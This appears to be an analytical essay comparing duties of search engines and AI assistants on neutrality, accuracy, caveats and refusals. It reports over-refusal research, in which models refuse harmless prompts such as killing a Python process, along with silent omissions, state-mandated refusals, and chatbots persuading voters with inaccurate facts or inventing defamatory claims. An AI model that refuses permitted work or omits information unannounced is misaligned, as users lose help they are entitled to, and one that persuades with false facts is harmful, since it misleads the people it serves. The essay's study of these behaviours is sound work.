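The US government has made political neutrality a condition for selling it language models. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 on writing these principles into contracts.

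The order permits partisan judgements if the user asked for them or can readily find out about them. That is stricter than OpenAI's position in October 2025, which let a developer build in a viewpoint without the user's knowledge. Vendors can show openness by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations, which gives them a commercial reason to publish these. OpenAI and Anthropic published their bias tests within four months of the order, though neither mentioned the order. Fortune (2025) judged that Anthropic's effort went well beyond typical marketing language.

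Supporters can argue that a government is entitled to choose what it buys, and that a civil servant drafting a letter needs a tool without a partisan slant, whichever party holds office. The rule covers only federal purchases, so it does not directly control what a company's assistant tells the public.

Critics, including civil liberties groups, reply that the order uses the government's buying power to push models towards the administration's own views. Its wording supports them, because it names as dogma a doctrine associated with one side and none associated with the other. Conservatives would hardly accept a Democratic order as neutral if it named only religious traditionalism as a dogma. The agency that buys the model also judges whether it complies, and the agency's leaders answer to a president with political interests, so a cautious vendor might avoid any answer likely to annoy the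 administration, including accurate ones.

The disclosure terms are easier to defend because they let outsiders see what a company told its model to do without requiring an official to decide which answers are neutral.

### Whether answers sway people more than lists

Search rankings can shift political opinions. In *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson gave undecided voters in the United States and India a mock search engine whose results favoured one candidate or another. Everyone could open the same pages, and only the order differed. Voters moved towards the favoured candidate, and many showed no sign of noticing the slant. The participants used an unfamiliar search engine for a single session, with no competing news or conversations, so the effect in a real campaign could be much smaller.

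Conversational models can shift opinions too. Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), had chatbots argue for a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and the conversations moved voters' preferences. The models persuaded mainly by offering relevant facts and evidence, some of which were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) that training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

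In most of these experiments, the researchers told the model to persuade, so the results show what an operator with a motive could do. They are much weaker evidence of how an ordinary answer to a question about taxes affects people. In an experiment closer to everyday use, people used assistants that had a partisan slant but had not been told to persuade anyone. Participants tended to move towards the assistant's side, even when it opposed their own party. But the researchers had created that slant with explicit partisan instructions, so it was probably stronger than any a developer would leave in by accident.

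None of this compares a ranked list with a generated answer. Researchers would have to give one group a slanted ranking and another group an answer with the same slant, written from the same pages, and measure how far each group's opinions shifted. The nearest evidence is the sponsored-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which instructions to persuade mattered far more than the chatbot format. People may treat books and politics differently, but if the result carries over, a political answer persuades through its wording and choice of facts.

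The experiments therefore don't establish that written answers are inherently more persuasive and so need a stricter standard. The better argument for a stricter standard is that a chatbot's answer has to contain the opposing case itself. A results page can be even-handed even when every page it lists is partisan, because the reader can open an opposing one. The links below an overview are a partial but weak excuse for omitting the opposing case, since few people who see an overview open them.

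The experiments suggest that the stricter standard should apply to the choice of facts. If facts persuade readers more than wording or stated opinions do, a tester who checks only for loaded words and stray opinions will miss the most effective kind of slant. An assistant could describe the tax debate in neutral language, give four accurate facts in favour of the tax and one against it, and persuade readers more than an open endorsement would.

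## Accuracy, uncertainty and warnings

A fact that persuades a reader does the most damage when it is false. A search engine does not vouch for the pages it lists, but an assistant that repeats a page's claim in its own sentence presents the claim as true. The argument for holding assistants to a stricter standard of accuracy runs as follows:

1. People who state a claim are responsible for it in a way that people who only point to someone else's claim are not.
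2. A results page points to other people's claims.
3. A written answer states claims, often without presenting them as anyone else's.
4. The operator of an assistant is therefore responsible for what its answers state, while a search engine's operator is not responsible for what the listed pages state.

Search engines sometimes state answers too. Since 2014, Google has shown "featured snippets", extracts from a page in a box above the other results. Someone who asked who invented stairs and saw only the bogus inventor's name in such a box would reasonably have taken it as Google's answer. The relevant distinction is therefore between pointing to sources and stating answers, rather than between search engines and assistants. But a snippet repeats a publisher's words and links to them, so an injured person knows whom to pursue, whereas an assistant can combine two pages into a claim that neither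 of them makes.

A reader who knows that one answer in ten is wrong still doesn't know which one. This weakens another objection, that sensible readers treat an answer as a lead to check because everyone knows language models make mistakes. An operator also can't offer answers as a way to avoid reading the pages and then expect everyone to read them.

A company can't excuse its model's output by arguing that the model has no beliefs and so can't assert anything, even if that is true of the model. Likewise, a firm that printed randomly generated accusations about its neighbours could not defend itself by explaining that nobody there believed them.

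### Three German rulings

In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine operator must act against an unlawful page in its results only after someone has notified it of a specific violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that operators have no contact with the people who wrote the pages and can't investigate their claims. It added that a general duty to check pages would endanger search engines, which people need in order to use the internet at all.

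On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich declined to extend this protection to AI Overviews. Two publishers had complained about the overview Google showed when someone searched for one of their names with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes", described subscription traps and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the first source the overview cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, and none of the linked pages connected that business to the publishers.

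The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it answered the question in its own words, under its own headings, and made claims that its sources did not. It also found that the reasons for protecting links did not apply, because Google can compare an overview with its source pages without contacting their authors, and people can use the internet without overviews. If Google were not liable, the publishers might have no remedy, since they could not sue the websites for something the websites never said.

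Google argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that people who make a statement don't normally escape liability just because others could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the headline. The court added that AI overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. After the ruling, Google repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

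The injunction bars Google from repeating eight of the ten statements that one of the publishers challenged. The ruling was not final when Connor reported it for Deutsche Welle in June, and Google said it would appeal.

A court in Aachen applied the same reasoning to AI Mode on 24 September. A doctor had found that searching for his name with the German word for release from duties produced an account of a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits that concerned another former professor. Pfitzer (2026) explains in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that the doctor notified Google twice, but Google declined to act. The court observed that Google could have checked his objections with its own AI, which would have identified the statements as false. It issued a preliminary injunction against three versions of the text.

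A Berlin court had taken a different view on 1 June, when a perfume company sued Google for trade mark infringement. Users had asked Google's AI features for cheaper scents that resembled famous brands, and the features named some and linked to their sellers. The court rejected the company's application (LG Berlin II, 2026), holding that a reasonably attentive user sees AI text as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create content of its own. It also found that Google does not control what the text contains, whereas the Munich court stressed that only Google can influence the algorithms.

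Trade mark law explains part of the difference, because the Berlin court had to decide whether Google was using the brand names in its own commercial communication. The texts differed too. *KI Flash* (2026), a comparison of the two rulings by the law firm SKW Schwarz, notes that the Berlin answers largely matched the ordinary search results, while the Munich overview added claims and advice. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Grünecker, finds the Berlin approach more realistic and warns that treating every answer as the operator's own could encourage excessive moderation.

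A cautious operator might indeed stop writing overviews about suspected scams, and shoppers would lose accurate warnings along with false ones. They would still have the list of results, so the loss would be smaller than if the operator removed the pages. The Munich reasoning is most convincing when an overview invents a connection. If the overview accurately repeats an accusation from a page, the injured person can pursue the page's publisher, so there is no case for treating Google as the only available defendant.

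All three rulings came from regional courts in urgent proceedings, so none of them settles German law. They also concerned orders to stop, which German courts can issue without proof that the operator was at fault. An operator could therefore have to correct a statement without owing damages for every mistake.

### Defamation cases in the United States

In the United States, Section 230 protects search engines from liability for information that someone else provided. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said they do not think it covers text written by generative AI. American cases have so far depended more on ordinary defamation law, which usually requires proof of fault.

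In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights organisation. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken this as fact, partly because he had seen warnings about errors. It also found no evidence that OpenAI was at fault or that Walters had suffered harm.

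The court therefore accepted a version of the defence that failed for Google in Munich. The journalist had access to the real lawsuit and soon established that the answer was wrong. A customer who sees an overview while looking up a company has less reason to check.

The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over statements by Bard, the predecessor of its Gemini assistant. He says that Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. On 24 July 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling does not decide whether Google is liable. Starbuck had earlier dropped a similar suit against Meta.

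A public figure suing for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and says the chatbot told him so. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this as a way of proving actual malice. The judge called the theory sensational but would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence. The chatbot's statement is weak evidence on its own, because a chatbot that makes up crimes could also make up an admission of bias.

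Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that former customers said they had cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a deceptive-sales lawsuit with the state's attorney general. The state had never sued it. If the complaint is accurate, these customers took the answer as fact rather than as a lead to check.

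Defamation law protects the people an answer describes, but an error can also injure the person who asked. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI in California, alleging that dangerous advice from ChatGPT led him to delay medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

### Errors about health and voting

Health answers often fail by leaving something out. AI Overviews scored poorly on physicians' criteria in the audit by Agnoli and colleagues. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without explaining that these vary with a patient's age and sex, so someone with a worrying result could have thought it was normal. Google withdrew overviews for some of those searches, but said its clinicians had found that much of the information the newspaper questioned was accurate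 and well sourced. Google and the newspaper could both be right, because a range that is accurate for one patient can mislead another.

Voting questions are easier to grade because they usually have an official answer. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

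Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. That concern is fair, since the same model can behave differently in a finished product, but the nonprofit says it got similar results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

A search engine can list an outdated page about a voter registration deadline, but the user may also see clues such as the page's date or the election office's site beside it. An assistant's answer may lack these clues, so it should name the state and the election and link directly to the official page.

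### When to say "I don't know"

A model abstains when it says it does not know instead of guessing. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how well models do this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained.

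| Model | Hallucination rate | Setting | Reported by Artificial Analysis in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | maximum effort | *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | maximum effort | *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | high effort | the same |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | not given | the same |

The 59% is the share of questions Astra guesses wrong among those it doesn't answer correctly, not among all questions. Suppose, with invented scores, that one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the other 20, giving about 12 wrong answers. A second model answers only 50 correctly and guesses wrong on 11% of the rest, giving five or six wrong answers. When these models answer, the first is wrong about 13% of the time and the second about 10%. If the first model had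 answered 95 correctly, it would be wrong only about 3% of the time, with the same hallucination rate. A user therefore needs both the accuracy score, which measures how much a model knows, and the hallucination rate, which measures how often it guesses when it doesn't know.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute much of this guessing to how developers grade models. Most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but not lower it. If a wrong answer instead lost k points and a right one earned 1, a model that was right with probability p could expect p − (1 − p)k points from answering. Answering would beat abstaining only when p was above k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 9, only when it is more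 than 90% likely.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question. A wrong answer in a pub quiz does little harm, but a voter who relies on a wrong deadline may lose her vote. If the assistant abstains, she spends a minute checking the election office's website. If the wrong answer is 20 times as bad as the right one is good, the assistant should answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. This threshold protects users only if the assistant estimates that probability well.

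Users lose less when a generative search feature declines to answer than when a chatbot does, because they still have the list of results. A chatbot can reduce the loss by searching, answering the part it can, and naming someone who can answer the rest.

### Four kinds of caveat

An assistant often has enough information to answer a question, but not enough to answer it without a caveat. A caveat is a sentence that qualifies the answer or warns about it, and caveats serve at least four purposes.

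| Kind | What it tells the reader | Example | Nearest precedent in search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | How firm the evidence is | "The evidence on milk supply comes from small studies." | A notice that results are changing quickly |
| Danger | What could cause harm | "Don't take it with another decongestant." | A box with a crisis line's number |
| Scope | Whom or what the answer covers | "This deadline applies only in Ohio." | The date and publisher shown with a result |
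| Moral comment | What the user ought to value or do | "Remember to treat people with respect." | A note about offensive results |

In 2021, Google introduced a notice for searches whose results are changing quickly. During breaking news, it says that reliable sources may not have published yet and suggests checking again later. An assistant needs this caveat more than a search engine does, because a confident paragraph can hide that its sources are an hour old and disagree. The notice is useful because most searches don't trigger it, whereas a line under every answer saying that AI can make mistakes gives no information about any particular answer.

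Search engines show a crisis-line box above the results for searches that suggest a risk of suicide. Not everyone who types those words needs help, and the searcher can scroll past the box. An assistant can likewise give a crisis line's number in a separate sentence and still answer the question.

Search engines offer almost no precedent for moral comments by assistants. The closest is from 2004, when an antisemitic site ranked near the top of Google's results for the word "Jew". Google kept the site in its results and added a link to a note explaining that the ranking did not reflect its views. The note was about Google's own results, whereas users object to assistants' moral comments because they tell users how to behave.

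### Whether caveats affect readers

Medical disclaimers have nearly vanished from model answers. For *A Longitudinal Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put the same medical questions to successive generations of models. In 2022, 26.3% of the answers included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was no substitute for a doctor. By 2025, fewer than 1% did. For answers about medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1%.

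A disclaimer that the model is not a doctor doesn't help anyone decide whether to take a tablet, but it may remind some people to be careful, so patients may have lost something when these disclaimers disappeared. Their disappearance also doesn't show that models now give more specific warnings instead.

Specific expressions of doubt can change what people believe. Kim, Liao and colleagues, in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The hedging reduced overreliance, but participants still accepted some wrong answers.

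*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated how accurate models were, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Matching the wording to the model's own confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. Adding three paragraphs of general caution could therefore make a weak answer look more thorough.

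Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that attaching warnings to some false news headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings, which they called the "implied truth effect". An assistant that hedges only some of its doubtful claims could mislead readers about the rest in the same way, though headlines from many publishers differ from sentences in one answer.

### A test of materiality

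These findings favour a few specific caveats over many general ones. One test for including a caveat is whether a reasonable user would act or believe differently without it. US courts apply a similar test to companies, which must disclose facts that a reasonable investor would consider important.

People ask the same question for different reasons, so the test has to cover every situation a person asking might plausibly be in. A caveat can belong in an answer even if it matters to only a few of the people asking, as the emergency number does in an answer about heart attacks.

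Take the question "How much paracetamol can an adult take in a day?" Paracetamol is the painkiller that Americans call acetaminophen. The standard British advice for adults is one or two 500 mg tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. An assistant might consider adding any of these sentences:

| Possible caveat | Kind | Decision it could change | Include it? |
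|---|---|---|---|
| "Count any paracetamol in cold and flu remedies." | Danger | Whether to take another tablet | Yes |
| "Ask a pharmacist first if you weigh under 50 kg or have liver disease." | Scope | How much to take | Yes |
| "If you have already taken more than this, get medical help now, even if you feel well." | Danger | Whether to go to hospital | Yes |
| "Medical knowledge is always evolving." | Uncertainty | None, because the limit is well established | No |
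| "I'm an AI, not a doctor." | Uncertainty | None that depends on the dose | No |
| "Try not to rely on painkillers." | Moral comment | None that the user asked about | No |

"Consult a healthcare professional" fails the materiality test on its own, but passes if it includes who should do so and why. An operator worried about lawsuits could claim that every warning is material, but that claim is harder to defend if the operator must name the decision each warning would change.

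The test applies only to caveats and cannot excuse a false answer. If the assistant gave the daily limit as 16 tablets, adding "check with your doctor" would not make the answer acceptable, just as Google's links did not excuse its overview in the Munich case.

Suppose a user asks for a satirical poem about a finance minister's tax plan. A closing reminder that politicians are people too, or that the plan has supporters, would not change any decision. The user knows what satire is and has chosen to write it. A caveat about uncertainty would also be out of place, because readers don't expect a satirical poem to forecast tax revenue.

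The assistant could reasonably add a note if the poem attributes an invented quotation to the minister and the user plans to post it online, since she may want to know that the minister never said it. One sentence after the poem is enough and won't weaken the joke. If she instead asks for a poem accusing a named neighbour of theft, a warning that publishing it could be defamatory might well change her mind about posting it.

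## Removal of results and refusal to answer

A refusal restricts the user more than a caveat does, because it withholds the answer. The norm for search engines is to list what they find unless the law or a stated policy gives them a reason not to, and they usually give somebody a way to learn of a removal and challenge it. This norm protects searchers, who can't look for a page they don't know exists, and publishers, who lose readers when a page drops out of the results.

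### What search engines withhold

How much notice Google gives depends on why it withholds a result.

| Reason | What disappears | What a searcher can see | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright complaint | The link, for every query | A note at the foot of the page, often linking to the complaint | The site owner |
| European delisting request | The link, for searches on a person's name | A general note that some results may be missing | The site owner, or the person if Google declines |
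| Spam penalty imposed by staff | The page, or its high rank | Nothing | The site owner |
| SafeSearch | Explicit images and pages | The setting itself | The searcher, who can usually switch it off |

SafeSearch, Google's filter for sexual and graphically violent material, is the mildest of these because users can usually restore the results it hides, unless a parent, school or network administrator has locked the setting.

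The European right to be delisted comes from the Google Spain case. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper lawfully published notices about an auction of a man's property to recover his debts, and years later they still came up when people searched for his name. In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can ask a search engine to remove such links from the results for their names, even if the publisher is allowed to keep the page online. According to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, Google must comply if the links are "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant", or excessive. Google's *Updating our “right to be forgotten” Transparency Report* adds that it must consider whether the public has an interest in finding the information.

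According to Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*, software sorts the requests, and trained reviewers handle those that are not straightforward. A legally spent conviction counts in favour of delisting, while political office or a role in public life counts against it. Delisting applies only to searches for the person's name. If John Smith gets an article about his trip to Paris delisted, a search for "john smith" no longer returns it, but a search for "trip to paris" still does.

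If Google declines, John Smith can take the matter to his national data protection authority. If Google agrees, it notifies the site owner where possible, without identifying Smith, and the owner can ask for a second review. Searchers also have an interest in the outcome, but they have no say in it.

Public logs partly make up for this. By February 2018, people had asked Google to delist 2.4 million web addresses and it had delisted 43% of them, according to VentureBeat's *Google has received 2.4 million right to be forgotten URL delisting requests* (2018). For copyright, Google publishes figures by copyright owner, reporting organisation and website. Its *Content removals due to copyright visible changes* notes that since May 2018 these have included the share of reported addresses that were not in its index. An outsider can therefore spot an organisation that files complaints in bulk without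 checking them.

### When online safety law reaches an assistant

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services to withhold some material. Since March 2025 they have had to reduce the risk that people encounter illegal content, such as terrorist material (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some lawful material, including content that promotes suicide or eating disorders.

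The Act defines a search service as one that lets people search more than one website or database. In its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), Ofcom explained how this applies to generative AI. According to DataGuidance's summary of the letter, the Act covers tools that modify or augment the results of an existing search engine, and tools that provide live internet results on their own platform. Google's AI Overviews seem to fit the first description, and a chatbot that searches the web seems to fit the second. However, in its discussion paper on answer engines, Ofcom declined to take a view on whether any particular provider runs a regulated search service.

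According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Two assistants could therefore produce the same illegal text but have different duties, because one retrieved it and the other generated it from its training. A developer could avoid the search duties by turning off web search, but this would also remove the links that let users check the assistant's answers.

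To close this gap, the government opened a consultation on 8 December 2026 on using a power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring more chatbots under the illegal content duties. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027 (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). Companies that break the duties can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

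None of this requires an assistant to refuse an adult's lawful question. But if a company risks a large fine for producing illegal content and much less for being unhelpful, it has a reason to refuse borderline requests too.

### Four ways to withhold an answer

A refusal, as distinct from an honest "I don't know", withholds something the system could have provided. Asked whether it is safe to breastfeed on Sudafed, an assistant could withhold in four ways:

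- *Open refusal*: it says that it will not answer medical questions.
- *Partial answer*: it says that the drug is safe for the baby and that it won't discuss effects on the mother.
- *Redirection*: it explains how to find a pharmacist.
- *Unannounced omission*: it says that the drug is safe for the baby and stops there.

Omitting information without saying so is the most harmful, because the mother has no reason to look further. She also can't tell whether an omission is accidental or due to a rule.

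In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how models decline requests by sending 200 harmful requests to 16 models. They classified the 3,200 replies by what each one delivered, since a model may announce a refusal and then answer anyway. In 77% of cases, the model replied without doing what the user had asked. Of those replies, 90% made the refusal explicit, 55% offered other help and 39% provided some.

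The reasons were less informative. Models cited ethics or the law in 70% of the refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited their developer's rules in 6% and claimed to be unable to help in 1%. More than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 included an apology, but almost none did by early 2026. Moral disapproval may suit a request for help with a violent crime, but models also expressed it in around 40% of refusals about suicide and self-harm, where clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. All the requests were harmful, so the figures don't show how models respond when they mistake a harmless question for a harmful one.

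Refusals also differ in how much they block. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* uses a five-step scale from 2026 that runs from a direct answer, through a partial answer and a plain refusal, to a shutdown. In a shutdown, the model rejects even safe, related requests, scolds the user or ends the conversation.

### The argument from availability

Users who object to a refusal often point out that they could have found the information anyway. Set out in full, their argument is:

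1. The information is lawfully one search away.
2. Repeating it adds no harm.
3. What adds no harm should not be withheld.
4. The assistant should therefore provide it.

The first premise is often true of each fact in an answer but not of the answer as a whole, since the facts may be spread over twenty pages. Whether it is true can also depend on the query. The article about John Smith's trip is lawful and online, but someone in Europe who searches for his name won't find it. An assistant that retrieved the article through a different search could use it in an answer about him and so undo the delisting.

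Google Spain also counts against the second premise. The court accepted that making a lawful page easier to find can harm the person it describes. An assistant can go further than a search engine in three ways. It can assemble scattered facts. A private person's employer, neighbourhood and weekly running route may all be public, but a stalker would find them more useful in one paragraph. It can tailor general information, so that someone who would have read about how locks work learns about the lock on a particular door. It can also help a user whose first attempt failed work out what went wrong.

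Defenders of availability can reply that only the added harm should count. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people ask a question and 20 of them mean to misuse the answer. With a search engine, five of the 20 would succeed, and with an assistant six would. Refusing then prevents one misuse, not six. If A is the number of additional misuses, H the harm each one does, N the number of other people asking and c what a refusal costs each of them, refusing does more good than harm only when

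A × H > N × c

When the assistant merely repeats a page, A is zero and refusing achieves nothing, while 99,980 people each lose perhaps a minute, or nearly 1,700 hours in all. When it assembles, tailors and troubleshoots, A rises, but so does c, because honest users benefit from the same help and would lose more than a minute without it. The case for refusing therefore depends on whether the help gives much more to the few who would misuse it than to everyone else, and on how bad the misuse would be, rather than on usefulness alone. If the harm could kill thousands of people, even a small A is enough to justify refusing.

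The reply is sound as long as "available" means available without an assistant. Otherwise, developers could all justify an answer by pointing to one another's assistants.

The third premise applies only to refusals based on harm. A court order, a copyright or a person's right to privacy can justify withholding something even when nobody can show that one more copy would do harm. But when harm is the only reason for refusing, the operator should have to explain what harm its assistant's answer would add.

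The argument therefore holds for a politician's career or the published side effects of a medicine, but weakens as the assistant does more of the work a searcher would otherwise have to do. In intermediate cases, a partial answer is often best. The assistant can give the general information a searcher would find and openly decline to apply it to a particular target.

### Refusing harmless questions

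Some refusals have no such justification. "How to kill a python process", an example from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is a programmer's question about stopping a program, but a model may refuse to answer because of the word "kill". Researchers call this over-refusal. XSTest, an early test with 250 handwritten safe prompts, showed that such reactions to individual words were a main cause. Its successor, OR-Bench, has 80,000 prompts that look toxic but are harmless.

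Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used both tests and two others to audit 21 models that anyone can download. On OR-Bench, they compared how often each model refused harmless prompts with how often it produced unsafe content in response to toxic ones.

| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Unsafe replies to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
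| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Qwen did well on both and Airavata did badly on both, so developers can't defend needless refusals by saying that safety requires them. Refusals also affected some groups more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and its predecessor declined to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

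These models are small, and several are old. Newer ones do much better on the standard tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found little room left for improvement on the classic over-refusal sets.

A model that passes the old tests can still refuse harmless work in a specialised setting. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) adapted OR-Bench to criminal law and tested small models of the kind a court might run on its own computers. The models refused more often when the prompt supplied a legal context or claimed legal authority. Someone with a professional reason to ask about crime may therefore get less help after explaining that reason.

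### Questions about politicians

The availability argument applies easily to basic facts about politicians. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to "tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. Evaluators marked only 3.3% of the 156,486 replies as refusals, but the rate varied with the language and the person's country. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about people born in China. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

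The researchers also counted silent omissions, in which a model left out a crime, or a contribution to a cause such as human rights, that at least 80% of the models mentioned. The models widely accused 310 people from developed countries outside the United States of a crime, and GPT-4o left out such an accusation for 9% of them. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but omitted a good deal about them, so counting only refusals would have made it look open.

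The omission figures are rough. A good answer does not always need what most models mention, and models that wrote shorter answers tended to omit more. Only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures had any accusation or achievement on which 80% of models agreed. The refusal count also has errors. It includes a reply from Gemini pointing out that two famous people were called Michael Collins, which is a sensible response to an ambiguous name. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

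Whether an assistant answers a question can depend on the language it is asked in, even when the facts are easy to find. In *The Silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh found that Google's Bard consistently refused to answer Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin, including ones that Google Search could answer.

In 2024 Google restricted what Gemini, Bard's successor, would say about elections. This policy was easier to justify than the availability argument suggests, because an assistant that gets a polling date wrong causes harm that the official page does not. Google was also open about withholding answers and directed users to Google Search instead. But the policy stopped people from getting Gemini's help with simple, settled facts about elections.

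### Silence that a state requires

China requires companies to restrict what their models say about politics. Rules that took effect in August 2023 prohibit, among other things, content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

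In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

Some inaccurate answers were worse than refusals because they gave readers unfamiliar with the subject no reason to suspect that anything was missing. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

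Training data could explain some of this, since decades of censorship have removed material from the Chinese web. But the gap between Chinese and other models was larger than the gap between Chinese and English prompts, and it was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, also came out before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor but caution that their comparison can't prove it.

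In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how the country in which a request is set affects whether a model refuses it. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in a fictional place. Kimi, for instance, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed a user in a Chinese city to official channels.

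Four American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. The study doesn't explain why. The refusals may have been meant to protect users for whom organising could be dangerous.

The Chinese models refused 60% of requests that involved mobilising people, compared with 33% of those that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people even when the cause supported the government. In a separate test, three of the four models correctly classified criticism as involving no mobilisation 95% of the time, so confusion between the two does not fully explain their refusals to help with criticism.

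The Chinese models mostly refused outright in English. In Chinese, 23% of their replies deflected the request, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. An audit that used only English, or counted only open refusals, would have missed much of what Chinese speakers encounter. Restrictions trained into a model that anyone can download may also carry over to every product built on it, including products for people with no connection to China.

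### What an assistant owes someone it refuses

The procedures for removing search results suggest four duties for an assistant: say that it is withholding something, say why, point the user elsewhere, and allow an appeal.

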